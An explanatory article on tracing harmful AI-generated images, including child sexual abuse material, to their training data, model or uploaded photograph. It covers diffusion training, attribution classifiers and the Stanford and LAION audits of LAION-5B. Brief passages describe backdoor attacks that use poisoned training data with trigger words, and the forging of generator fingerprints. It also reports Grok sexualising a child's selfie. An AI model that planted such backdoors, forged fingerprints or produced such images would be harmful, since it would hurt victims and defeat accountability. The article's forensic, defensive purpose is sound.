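# Tracing harmful AI-generated images back to their training data

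## How an image generator depends on its training data

Tracing a harmful AI-generated image means identifying the training images that enabled a model to make it. A developer may need this information to decide what to delete, a person shown in the image may want to know whether a company trained on her photographs, and a court may need to determine who is responsible. Most of the research concerns diffusion models, the type of generator behind Stable Diffusion and many similar systems. A diffusion model learns from its training images how to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. How much anyone can trace depends on what the model retains from training.

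### Learning to remove noise

The standard training method comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020). The training program picks a random image and a step number between 1 and 1,000, then mixes random noise into the image in a proportion set by the step number. At step 1 the image looks untouched, and at step 1,000 less than one per cent of its original strength is left. A neural network receives the mixture and outputs an estimate of the noise. The program compares this estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the next estimate will be slightly better. It then repeats the process with other images.

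The quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, fits on one line:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,c,t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right],\quad x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

- $\theta$ stands for the network's weights.
- $x_0$ is a clean training image and $c$ is its caption, turned into numbers.
- $t$ is the step number and $\epsilon$ is the noise that the program added.
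- $x_t$ is the noisy image. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, and sets how much of the original survives.
- $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ is the network's guess at the noise.
- The double bars and the square mean: subtract the guess from the true noise at every point, square the differences and add them up.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the random choices of image, step and noise.

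To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in the image, subtracts part of that estimate, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats until the last step. The program doesn't look up any training images during this process.

The network usually cannot recover the exact noise, because many different clean images could lie behind the same noisy one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that guessing the average of these possibilities minimises a squared loss. An ordinary prediction therefore combines many images, which is one reason tracing is hard. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) describes some newer systems, known as flow-matching models, that predict the direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself. They learn from captioned images in much the same way.

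Captions steer the process as an extra input at every step. A separate network called a text encoder turns the words into lists of numbers, and a mechanism called cross-attention lets each region of the picture draw on the words most relevant to it. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this arrangement, and Stable Diffusion grew out of that work. During training, pictures of dogs tend to have captions about dogs, so the network learns what to expect behind the noise when those words are present. When a user generates an image, their prompt takes the caption's place.

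Rombach and colleagues also ran the diffusion process on compressed images instead of pixels. A separate network called an autoencoder compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers, the diffusion model works on that grid, and a decoder expands the result into a picture. Developers can train the autoencoder once and reuse it. They often reuse an existing text encoder as well. According to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), Stable Diffusion typically uses a pre-trained one called CLIP. A finished generator can therefore depend on three sets of training data, one each for the autoencoder, the text encoder and the diffusion model. Searching only the diffusion model's dataset would then miss some of the data that shaped the generator.

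### Why the weights hold no index

Before training, an image generator's weights are random numbers. Each training step adjusts them slightly in response to some of the images, and the next step adjusts the same weights again in response to others. No weight corresponds to a single image, and the standard training procedure keeps no record of which images changed which weights.

In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a picture agency sued the company behind Stable Diffusion in the English High Court. The judge wrote that "the model itself does not store training data", while "a large part of its functionality is indirectly controlled via the training data". Getty Images accepted that the model held no copies of its photographs, but argued that the model was an infringing copy on other grounds. The court rejected that argument, and Getty took the case to the Court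 of Appeal, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports.

A model stores no image files, but it can sometimes reproduce a training image because its weights encode that image closely enough. This is called memorisation. According to Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025), the technical experts in the case agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images derived wholly or partly from a training image.

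A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly would generate near-exact copies of its training images, as Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*. Practical models avoid this because their developers stop training long before that point, and the time a model needs to start memorising grows in proportion to the number of training images. In Marion and Wu's experiments, memorisation began later with larger datasets and sooner with larger models. Marion and Wu used at most 16,384 tiny images, and they say it is not entirely clear whether all their findings carry over to larger systems.

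Large models still memorise some images. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (Gu, 2024) describes work that extracted more than a thousand training images from leading models of the time. Removing duplicates from the training set is a common defence, since a model trains on a repeated photograph many more times than on other images. However, Gu notes that models can memorise parts of their data even without duplicates.

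### From web page to output

Between a photograph on a website and a generated picture there is a chain:

web page → dataset entry → base model → fine-tuned model → user's input → output

Harm can enter at any of these links, and different people control them.

An image can be harmful before it enters a dataset, as when someone uploads a record of abuse or posts a private picture without consent. On a typical web page an image has an address and a short text description, and dataset builders run programs that collect such pairs in bulk. LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of them, is the best-known result. These programs also collect harmful pictures unless a filter catches them. The descriptions become captions in the dataset, so a slur in one can make the entry for an ordinary portrait harmful. Gu describes backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds altered examples to the training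 data so that a chosen trigger word later makes the model produce a chosen image. Some researchers have planted the backdoor in the text encoder instead.

The base model is the model trained on the full dataset. It can combine subjects it learned from separate, harmless photographs into a scene that none of them showed. A harmful output therefore does not prove that the training set contained a harmful image of the same kind.

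Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, called the base model, on far less data than the original training needed. It can use the procedure described above, except that the weights start from their finished values instead of random ones. Gu's survey covers personalisation, a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model a new concept, such as a particular object or person, from a few examples and sometimes from a single one. The person who fine-tunes a model may have no connection with the base model's developer. If the images responsible for a harmful output were added during fine-tuning, even a thorough search of the original dataset will not find them. The base model still supplies nearly everything else in the picture.

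The image also depends on the user's input, which may be a written prompt or, as the High Court noted of Stable Diffusion, a "seed" image. A user who uploads a photograph of a classmate and asks for a degrading version has supplied the classmate's likeness, so the training data need not include any image of the classmate. But Gu notes that seemingly harmless prompts sometimes produce nudity, in which case the user contributed very little. Finally, the service's operator may or may not screen the output, and whoever receives it may pass it off as a real photograph.

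### Four questions that people confuse

Suppose that an investigator has a generated picture and a particular photograph that may lie behind it. There are four separate things to ask:

1. Was the photograph in the dataset?
2. Did the developer use it in training?
3. Can the model reproduce it?
4. Did it cause this output?

The usual way to check whether a photograph is in a dataset is to compare hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from files. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. Two matching cryptographic hashes are for practical purposes proof that two files are identical, but resizing the picture or saving it in another format breaks the match. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same through such changes. One simple design shrinks the picture to a small grey grid and records, as a string of ones and zeros, which cells are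 brighter than their neighbours. If two strings differ in only a few positions, they probably come from the same picture, though different pictures occasionally match too.

Hashes are especially useful for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because a checker can compare a dataset with a list of hashes of known images without viewing any images. The method cannot find images that are not on the list. It also does not work on a trained model, which contains no image files to hash.

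An image can be in a dataset without having been used to train the model. The developer may have filtered it out or trained on only part of the dataset. If the dataset contains links, the image may have been removed from the web before anyone downloaded it. When the training set is secret, researchers use membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in it. One version uses the loss described above, which tends to be lower for images the model has trained on.

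A model may be unable to reproduce a photograph it was trained on, which according to Marion and Wu is the normal case for a large dataset. If a model can reproduce a photograph, that is fairly good evidence that the developer used it in some form, though perhaps from a copy on another website. Even then, the photograph may have no influence on the image the model generates from a different prompt.

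### Resemblance and causation

Causation is the hardest of the four to establish, but also the easiest to assume when an output resembles a training image. Suppose a user asks for a brown-and-white terrier on a beach, and the dog in the result has the same tilt of the head and the same wet fur as the dog in one training photograph. The training set also holds thousands of other terriers and many beaches. If the developer had left that photograph out, retrained the model and used the same prompt and starting noise, the model might well have produced much the same dog. In that case, the photograph resembles the output but did not cause it.

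Working out what the model would have produced if certain data had been left out of training is called a counterfactual test. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) use it in *The Journey, Not the Destination* to define the goal of tracing, and warn that visual similarity "is not always reliable" as a check. For a small model, they estimated which training images pushed each step of generation towards the final picture and which pushed it away. In one example, once the process had settled on a horse, the images pushing away from the final picture began to show horses too. A training image that resembles an output can evidently push the model away from that output as well as towards it.

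Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence that the dog example is realistic in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They split a collection of celebrity photographs, filtered for duplicates, into two sets with no image in common, trained one model on each, and started both models from the same noise. With 100 photographs or fewer per set, each model produced near-copies of its own training images. With 100,000 per set, the two models produced nearly identical faces that no longer resembled photographs in either set. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) reports the same transition in another type of diffusion model. The length of training also matters. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), models trained on separate sets of only 2,048 faces also generated nearly identical images until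 they began to memorise their training data.

If a model that never saw any of the first set's photographs draws almost the same face, it is hard to argue that any one of those photographs was necessary for it. The training data still mattered, because both sets consisted of celebrity faces and a model trained on nothing like faces would not have drawn one. A model can need a group of images without needing any particular image in it, so with harmful output it often makes more sense to ask about a whole category of training images than about one file. The models in these experiments were also small, worked without prompts, and were trained on a narrow subject with plentiful examples. A web-scale model asked for something that appears in only a few of its training images may depend much more heavily on those few.

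Training data attribution means estimating which training images, or groups of images, caused an output. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, describe the aim as finding the training images that "most significantly influenced" a generated one. Gu distinguishes it from model attribution, which means identifying the generator that made a given image. The two are easy to confuse because both work backwards from a suspect image, but an investigator has to identify the generator first to know whose training data to examine.

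## Finding out which model and which input made the image

An investigator has to identify the input as well as the generator, because the harmful part of a picture may not come from training data at all. It can come from three places:

- The base model's training set. The user typed a prompt, and the model drew on what it learned in its original training.
- A later fine-tune. The person or the kind of scene in the picture comes from the fine-tuning images.
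- A photograph the user uploaded. The model altered it, and the victim's likeness came in with the upload.

*Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, a case study by the child-safety non-profit Thorn, makes much the same distinctions. Some offenders misuse an open base model, some fine-tune one on existing abuse images to make new images of the same children, and some sexualise innocent photographs.

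If the base model is responsible, investigators would search the developer's dataset, which may hold billions of images. If a fine-tune is responsible, they would search the images its maker collected. An uploaded photograph may not be in any dataset, in which case the evidence is on the user's device or the service's servers. An image can also come from all three sources, as when a user uploads a photograph to a fine-tuned model.

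### A selfie that need never have been training data

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that around New Year 2026, someone gave Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, a child's "before-school selfie" and had it show her in a bikini. Grok could take her likeness from the selfie, so the same edit would work on a photograph taken after the model was trained. The model needed to learn only how bodies, clothes and light look in general, which it could have done from ordinary pictures of other people. Deleting every photograph of her from the training set would probably have made no difference.

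The example comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse. It covers the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, just after X let users edit posted images with one click. The researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok's image feature produced in that period. An AI tool picked out the photorealistic sexualised images of people. Its F1 score, which falls when the tool misses such images or flags others by mistake, was 95%. To find images of children, the researchers used an AI-assisted process and then checked by hand that the person was clearly under 18.

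The Center counted 12,995 sexualised images, or 65% of the sample, which scales up to about 3 million. Of these, 101 appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000. The second estimate is rough because it rests on so few images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualised" was also broad and included anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so 3 million is not a count of illegal images or of victims. The New York Times (2026) made a deliberately conservative estimate that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The two figures differ partly because the Center also counted men and children.

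The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell which images in its estimate were altered photographs and which were pictures users made from text alone. The estimate also doesn't show how many of the people pictured had consented.

### Logs, metadata and watermarks

The company running a service is in a much better position because its logs can record the account, time, prompt, model version and any uploaded image for each request. If a log entry links the picture to an uploaded photograph, that photograph is almost certainly the source of the likeness. If the log also holds the random starting noise, or the number that generates it, the company can rerun the request and see whether the same picture comes out.

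Logs don't help when the company never stored the uploads or has deleted them. Outsiders also need the company's cooperation or a court order to see the logs. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into sexualised images on the platform.

Metadata is text stored in an image file alongside the picture. Some image-generation programs write the prompt, the settings and the model's name there, and some services add a signed statement that the picture is AI-generated. This information is very helpful when it survives, but many websites strip metadata from uploads, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. You can therefore infer almost nothing about where a picture came from if its metadata is missing. Anyone can also write false metadata if there is no signature to check.

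A watermark is a pattern hidden in the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot. If every service used its own watermark, a detection program could identify the service that made a picture. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EditTrack*, call this "generally impractical" because all the providers would have to cooperate. A photographer could instead watermark her own photographs and look for the mark in suspicious pictures. When Jiang and colleagues tried this with a recent watermarking method, AI editing often made the mark undetectable.

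### Recognising a generator from the picture alone

Without a log or a label, investigators can try a classifier, a neural network trained on images from each candidate generator to recognise which one made a picture. This can work because generators leave faint statistical traces, for example from the way they enlarge a small grid of numbers into a full-sized image.

*ImageAttributionBench* (Mou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 classifiers on images from 31 generators, 17 open and 14 commercial. In the easier test, each classifier was trained on all the subjects that appeared in the test images. In the harder one, it was trained on a single subject, such as cats, and then had to identify the generators of images of other subjects. The study also repeated both tests after shrinking, compressing or blurring the images, as often happens when people share them online.

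| Test pictures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiar subjects, clean | 90.4% |
| Familiar subjects, degraded | 47.3% |
| Unfamiliar subjects, clean | 45.6% |
| Unfamiliar subjects, degraded | 24.2% |

Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time, so even the last figure is better than chance. The classifier that did best on degraded pictures averaged 90% on them, but it scored below 40% on clean pictures of subjects it hadn't been trained on. That weakness is serious for abuse imagery because few researchers can lawfully collect thousands of abusive pictures from every generator, so a classifier would probably be used in a real case without having been trained on such pictures.

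Fine-tunes are harder to tell apart than separately developed models, because they share an architecture and fine-tuning changes the weights relatively little. In *Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion*, Dayal, Garg and Sen (2026) built a classifier to tell apart ten versions of one open model, the base and nine fine-tunes. It identified the right version 99.03% of the time on familiar kinds of prompt and 88.55% on unfamiliar ones, though only 70.5% on unfamiliar ones for one fine-tune. A simpler classifier that used only visual style reached 87.59% on familiar prompts, so style accounts for much of the difference between fine-tunes. However, style is an unreliable clue because users can change it with a prompt.

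These are also closed tests, in which the right answer is always on the list. If a picture comes from an eleventh version, a classifier like Dayal and colleagues' will still assign it to one of the ten. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) addresses this problem by adding unlabelled images from many sources to the training data, so that the classifier learns to separate one target generator from everything else. But the paper says that any fixed collection of generators "will inevitably become outdated".

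*Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) replaces the fixed list with a register of known generators. The method extracts a fingerprint from the least significant bits of a picture's pixel values and looks for the closest match in the register. Adding a new generator takes a few example images, sometimes just one, and doesn't require full retraining. But blurring distorts the fingerprint, and people can add a generator only if they have pictures known to come from it. Nobody else is likely to have such pictures from a fine-tune that one person keeps on a private computer.

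Some people will also try to fool the classifier. *SPRINT* (2025) cites evidence that attackers can often remove or forge the fingerprints that public methods rely on. A forged fingerprint could make a picture look like it came from another company's model. A classifier's result is therefore a reasonable guide to which model to examine first, but on its own it is weak evidence against a developer.

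### Testing a suspected original

Sometimes a victim recognises the photograph behind a fake. Jiang and colleagues designed EditTrack for this situation. It takes the original photograph, the suspect picture and a list of candidate editing models, and works in four steps:

1. A captioning program describes both pictures, and EditTrack combines the descriptions into an editing instruction.
2. Each candidate model applies that instruction to the original photograph and, separately, to the suspect picture.
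3. EditTrack measures how closely each result resembles the suspect picture in layout, content and colour.
4. A classifier uses these measurements to name one of the candidate models or to conclude that none of them made the suspect picture from that photograph.

The reasoning is that a model given the same photograph and a similar instruction tends to produce a similar edit. It also tends to change an image little when asked to repeat an edit it has already made, whereas another model's results tend to look different. Jiang and colleagues report consistently high accuracy across five editing models and six datasets. The method needs neither the user's original prompt nor access to the models' weights, so it can work with commercial services.

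The method works only if the candidates include the right photograph and the right model. The investigator also has to run the suspect picture through every candidate, which for CSAM requires legal authority to handle the material. A commercial service may refuse to run it. A positive result would still be useful to a victim, because it would point to a particular photograph as the source without anyone having to search a training set.

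### Open models on private computers

An open model is one whose weights anyone can download. Someone who runs one on their own computer creates no service logs, and can delete the metadata and turn off any watermarking. They can also fine-tune the model or merge it with others, producing a version that isn't among the models any classifier is built to identify.

In these cases, the best evidence is usually the computer, and without it investigators may have only the image. If police seize the computer, they may find the model file, the prompts, an original photograph or a folder of fine-tuning images. A cryptographic hash can show that the model file is identical to a published one.

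The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, often has to work from the image itself. Its analysts label an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes or if the victim says so, according to Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026). The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that analysts used to rely on an overly polished look, but AI images have become harder to recognise, and by 2025 many were grainy, badly lit and ordinary. The IWF may therefore be missing some.

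*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified 6,310 AI-generated still images that met the legal definition of CSAM, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. The IWF's own page on 2025 gives a slightly higher total of 4,586, about 1% of all the abuse images it recorded that year. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives 8,029 for 2025, but that figure includes videos. These figures count only what analysts found and assessed, so they don't measure how much of this material exists or how many images came from a base model, a fine-tune or an upload.

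Reports from children give some idea of how often people alter real photographs. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) helps run Report Remove, a British service for under-18s who want sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports in which the child believed at least some of the images were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026). Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 involved illegal images. The counts of fakes rely on what the children believed, and "fake" includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI.

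### Why small fine-tuning sets are easier to trace

A fine-tune is hard to recognise from its pictures, but once investigators have the model and its training images, tracing is much easier than for a base model, partly because there are fewer images to check. A set that teaches a model one person's appearance may contain 20 photographs, so an investigator can look at all of them, which is impossible with the billions used to train a base model.

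Each photograph also has more effect. In a set of 20, each one makes up 5% of the data, and the training program uses it many times. In Marion and Wu's experiments, models began to memorise smaller datasets sooner, which suggests that near-copies are more likely too. Their models started from random weights, though, so the exact numbers may not apply to fine-tuning.

The most useful difference between a fine-tuned model and a web-scale model is that an investigator can compare the fine-tuned model with its base model, which is the same model without the fine-tuning data. The investigator can give both models the same prompt and the same starting noise. If the fine-tuned model repeatedly draws a particular private individual and the base model never does, the fine-tuning set is almost certainly the cause. To test a single photograph, the investigator can repeat the fine-tuning without it,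 which usually doesn't take long. The same test on a web-scale model would mean repeating the entire original training. Other methods can estimate the influence of individual images in a fine-tune with less computation.

All of this depends on having the files, and whoever fine-tuned the model may have deleted the training images. Known victims are a partial exception, because child-protection bodies may already hold earlier images of them, which investigators can use as a short list to test. The Internet Watch Foundation says its analysts often see new AI images of well-known victims, and that some of the models they found were clearly based on such victims' likenesses. But a new image of a known victim does not by itself prove that someone fine-tuned a model on images of her, because many models need only a single reference image, according to Euronews.

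## Searching a public dataset for abusive material

When a harmful image comes from a base model, investigators have to search the developer's original dataset, but most developers keep theirs secret. The LAION-5B dataset was public, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. Two groups have searched it for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and published their counts. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of online services, published an audit by its chief technologist, David Thiel, in December 2023. LAION, the German non-profit that built the dataset, published the results of its clean-up in August 2024.

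### What LAION-5B contains

LAION-5B lists links to pictures but doesn't contain the pictures themselves. In its first statement on the audit, LAION (2023) described more than 5.85 billion entries that offer "only links to content on the public web". Each entry holds a picture's web address, caption, dimensions and some automatic scores, including an estimate of how likely the picture is to be sexually explicit. To train a model on the dataset, developers download the list and run a program that fetches the pictures from their original sites.

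In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Thiel about how LAION compiled the list. LAION took image addresses and descriptions from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A machine-learning model then discarded pairs whose description clearly didn't match the image. LAION also tried to filter out illegal material with keywords, some of which Thiel thought were poorly chosen. He told Hendrix that with advice from a child-safety organisation, LAION could have removed every known abuse image at this stage.

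Known abuse images were still on ordinary websites partly because platforms usually check a picture only when someone uploads it. A platform that starts scanning uploads may never check what its users posted earlier, and a picture can go online years before anyone adds its hash to a list. Thiel assumes this explains a reasonable amount of the material his team found on large, mainstream platforms, and he suggests those platforms scan their old content too.

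Links also stop working, and about 30% of those Thiel's team checked were dead. Two developers who downloaded the pictures a year apart would therefore have different collections, and an auditor in 2023 could not see everything a developer had used in 2022.

### How the Stanford audit worked

People had suspected the problem for years. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) quotes a 2021 message from LAION's lead engineer saying that the team had tried to eliminate such images but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious entry to the company hosting the dataset. Seven months later an engineer replied that the link was dead and that LAION had removed the entry anyway. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, later found an entry with a disturbing caption and alerted Thiel. Thiel told Hendrix that the first sample his team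 tested produced no matches, but in September 2023 the team began working out how to search the dataset properly.

The team could not legally look at the pictures it was searching for. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, therefore combined several automated methods with confirmation by outside bodies:

1. The team selected entries that LAION's own scores rated most likely to be explicit.
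2. It sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each picture, computes a perceptual hash and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. The team never downloaded the pictures itself.
3. It passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose analysts may lawfully view such material. They confirmed the match, rejected it or recorded that they could not judge the person's age.
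4. It searched the dataset for pictures similar to the confirmed ones and put those through PhotoDNA too.
5. It ran a classifier built by Thorn on pictures that PhotoDNA had not matched, to look for abuse images that were not on any list, and sent the highest-scoring ones to C3P.
6. It compared the cryptographic hashes stored in the dataset with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of CSAM in the United States.

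The similarity search in step 4 uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from pictures. Pictures with similar content get similar numbers. A k-nearest-neighbour search starts from one picture's embedding and returns the *k* entries whose embeddings are closest to it. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the results for one segment of the dataset. The team started with 27 matches and found 2,773 candidates, about 100 for each. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of them to known abuse images. The 88 included only 43 different images, because some appeared as many as eight times.

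About one in 22 working candidates was therefore a match, a far higher proportion than a random sample of the dataset would contain. C3P checked the matches before using them as starting points because the search finds similar images. If an unrelated photograph had been included, the search would have returned more unrelated photographs.

The team had to be selective because PhotoDNA, as Thiel remembered it, accepts five queries a second by default. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion entries would take about 37 years. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the team examined more than 32 million entries, or about 0.5% of the dataset.

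The audit found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them. The other 2,218 may also include real matches. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that C3P confirmed matches "where possible", and an analyst cannot view a picture whose link has died. Thiel called the result a significant undercount because the lists of known images are incomplete, many pictures had gone offline, the team had no access to the original collection, and the scores it used to choose entries are not very accurate.

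The Stanford Internet Observatory's summary also states that image generators "are trained directly on CSAM" from LAION-5B. The audit showed only that the dataset contained links to CSAM, which does not prove that a particular model trained on the pictures. Thiel told Hendrix that the developers of the earliest models used a broad portion of the dataset, including entries rated explicit, and that most of the CSAM he found was among those entries. This is a good reason to think that some models did train on CSAM. Stability AI told The Register that its models used "a filtered subset", but did not say whether that subset contained any CSAM.

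### LAION's clean-up

LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel published. LAION (2024) describes how it then searched the dataset using hashes from the IWF, C3P and Thiel. LAION already had cryptographic hashes of the pictures, which it had computed in early 2023 to stop an attacker from putting a different picture behind an existing link.

With these hashes, LAION did not have to open a single link. It could even find pictures that had since gone offline.

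| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matching links |
|---|---|---|
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Total without repeats | | 2,236 |

The IWF and C3P lists together held 16.2 million hashes. The three match counts add up to 2,861, but some links matched more than one list, so there were 2,236 different links. LAION removed all of them and released the result as Re-LAION-5B. A developer who downloads the pictures can compare them with LAION's stored hashes and reject any file that has changed since LAION checked it.

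The number of matches depended heavily on which list was used. C3P's list was about six times as long as the IWF's but produced 63 times as many matches. If LAION had used only the IWF's list, it would have found 18 links and might have concluded that the dataset was almost clean. Developers who report finding no known CSAM in a dataset should therefore say which lists they used.

### Whether 2,236 is an upper bound

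LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential CSAM that its partners knew of in July 2024, and says this refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links. It also thinks far fewer than 2,236 still worked. LAION subtracted the 1,008 links that Thiel had validated as live and concluded that the other 1,228 were very likely dead. But this assumes that Thiel's team had checked all 2,236 links, and the team examined only a small part of the dataset.

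For tracing, the number of links that still work also matters less, because a developer may have downloaded a picture before its link died.

Thiel gave a higher estimate, telling Hendrix that the true number was probably at least 30% larger than what his team found, because of the dead links. If 30% of links are dead and they were as likely as the others to lead to CSAM, the working links account for only 70% of the total, and the true number is about 43% larger than the number found (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Thiel expected CSAM to disappear faster than other pictures, which would raise the figure further. His "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what his team found.

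He did not say which count he was multiplying. Multiplying the 1,008 validated entries gives a range of about 2,000 to 5,000, and multiplying the 3,226 suspected ones gives about 6,500 to 16,000. LAION's 2,236 falls inside the first range and well below the second.

LAION's own figures show that its search missed a lot. The IWF and C3P lists account for at most 1,147 (1,129 plus 18) of the 2,236 links. At least 1,089, nearly half, matched only the hashes that Thiel supplied. The search probably missed many of these because they were resized or re-saved copies of known images, which PhotoDNA can recognise but a cryptographic hash cannot. Some of the 1,089 may be false alarms, since Thiel's list was almost as long as his count of suspected entries and so probably included unconfirmed ones.

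Thiel's team found those extra links while examining about 0.5% of the dataset. In the rest, LAION could find only exact copies of listed pictures. To look for altered copies, it would have needed perceptual hashes, and computing those requires the pictures, many of which have gone offline.

Both searches also relied heavily on lists of known material. LAION's check would miss an abuse photograph that no hotline had received, even if the file were unaltered. Thiel's classifier could have caught some such photographs, but only among the entries his team selected.

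So 2,236 is an upper bound only on the CSAM that LAION could find by comparing exact hashes with the lists it had, not on all the CSAM in LAION-5B. LAION partly acknowledges this with the phrase "known to our partner organizations", but its claim that the true number is in the range of one or two thousand "and not larger" goes further than the evidence.

LAION is right, however, that people should not simply scale up the Stanford count. Applying the rate of 3,226 suspected entries in 32 million to the full dataset would give about 590,000, but that number is meaningless because Thiel's team deliberately searched where CSAM was most likely to be. Thiel's own guess of two to five times the count is much more cautious, but he offered no calculation for the upper end. A total of several thousand is plausible, but neither search can establish it.

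Re-LAION-5B may also contain less CSAM than if LAION had relied on the hash search alone. From the main research version, LAION removed about 65 million entries that had both a high score for explicit content and suspicious text. These probably included some CSAM that was not on any list, but nobody inspected the pictures, so the amount is unknown.

### False alarms in billions of images

A classifier can look for abuse images that are not on any list. But CSAM is extremely rare in a web-scale dataset, so even a very accurate classifier run on the whole dataset would produce far more false alarms than correct results.

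Suppose that a classifier finds every abuse image and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the harmless ones. LAION-5B has about 5.8 billion images, of which perhaps 2,000 are CSAM. The number of false alarms is then

$$5{,}800{,}000{,}000\times 0.0001=580{,}000$$

and the share of flagged images that are really CSAM is

$$\frac{2{,}000}{2{,}000+580{,}000}\approx 0.34\%$$

About one flag in 290 would be correct. If an analyst needed ten seconds for each image, checking all the flagged images would take more than 1,600 hours, and only a few organisations have analysts who are allowed to do it. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless image in 2.9 million. Thiel's team reduced this problem by running the classifier on a narrower selection and sending only the top results to C3P.

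According to Amazon's transparency report for 2025, the company sent NCMEC 1,098,047 reports about images and videos that it had found on the public web and removed before training its models. When people reviewed the reports, they confirmed CSAM in 4,376 of them, or about one in 250. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 as false alarms.

These reports came from hash matching. Amazon said in a letter to US Senator Chuck Grassley that it had scanned for known CSAM. With perceptual hashes, the user decides how close two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser setting finds more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures. A company spokesperson said Amazon had chosen an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything (The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, 2026).

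Outsiders had trouble interpreting the reports. A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society wrote about wondering whether the reports concerned AI-generated images. After learning that Amazon had been matching hashes, the researcher concluded that every report had flagged known CSAM involving real victims. Amazon's later review showed that very few had. Anyone who counts hash matches without checking them, or without knowing how loosely the hashes were matched, can be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

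Classifiers also miss abuse images, and their makers rarely publish how many. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) discuss an exception in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. In November 2026 OpenAI published test results for a new CSAM classifier that it had trained and tested on restricted data with NCMEC's help. The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the results. An audit that relied only on a classifier like this would undercount abuse images and would miss those of Black children most often. An auditor who knows the miss rates can roughly correct for them. Rodriguez and colleagues say that other makers of such classifiers don't publish this information, so nobody can tell whether theirs do better.

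### Removing links without revealing them

Thiel told Hendrix that he had started out hoping simply to find the links and delete them. He then realised that deleting them could help people who were looking for abuse images. The sites that host datasets keep a log of every change, so removing a few thousand entries would create a public record of which links led to CSAM. Even without the log, anyone with an old copy could identify the deleted links by comparing it with the new one. Thiel was not sure whether publishing such a list would be legal. He concluded that LAION would have to change the dataset much more drastically, for example by removing all explicit material or all images of children.

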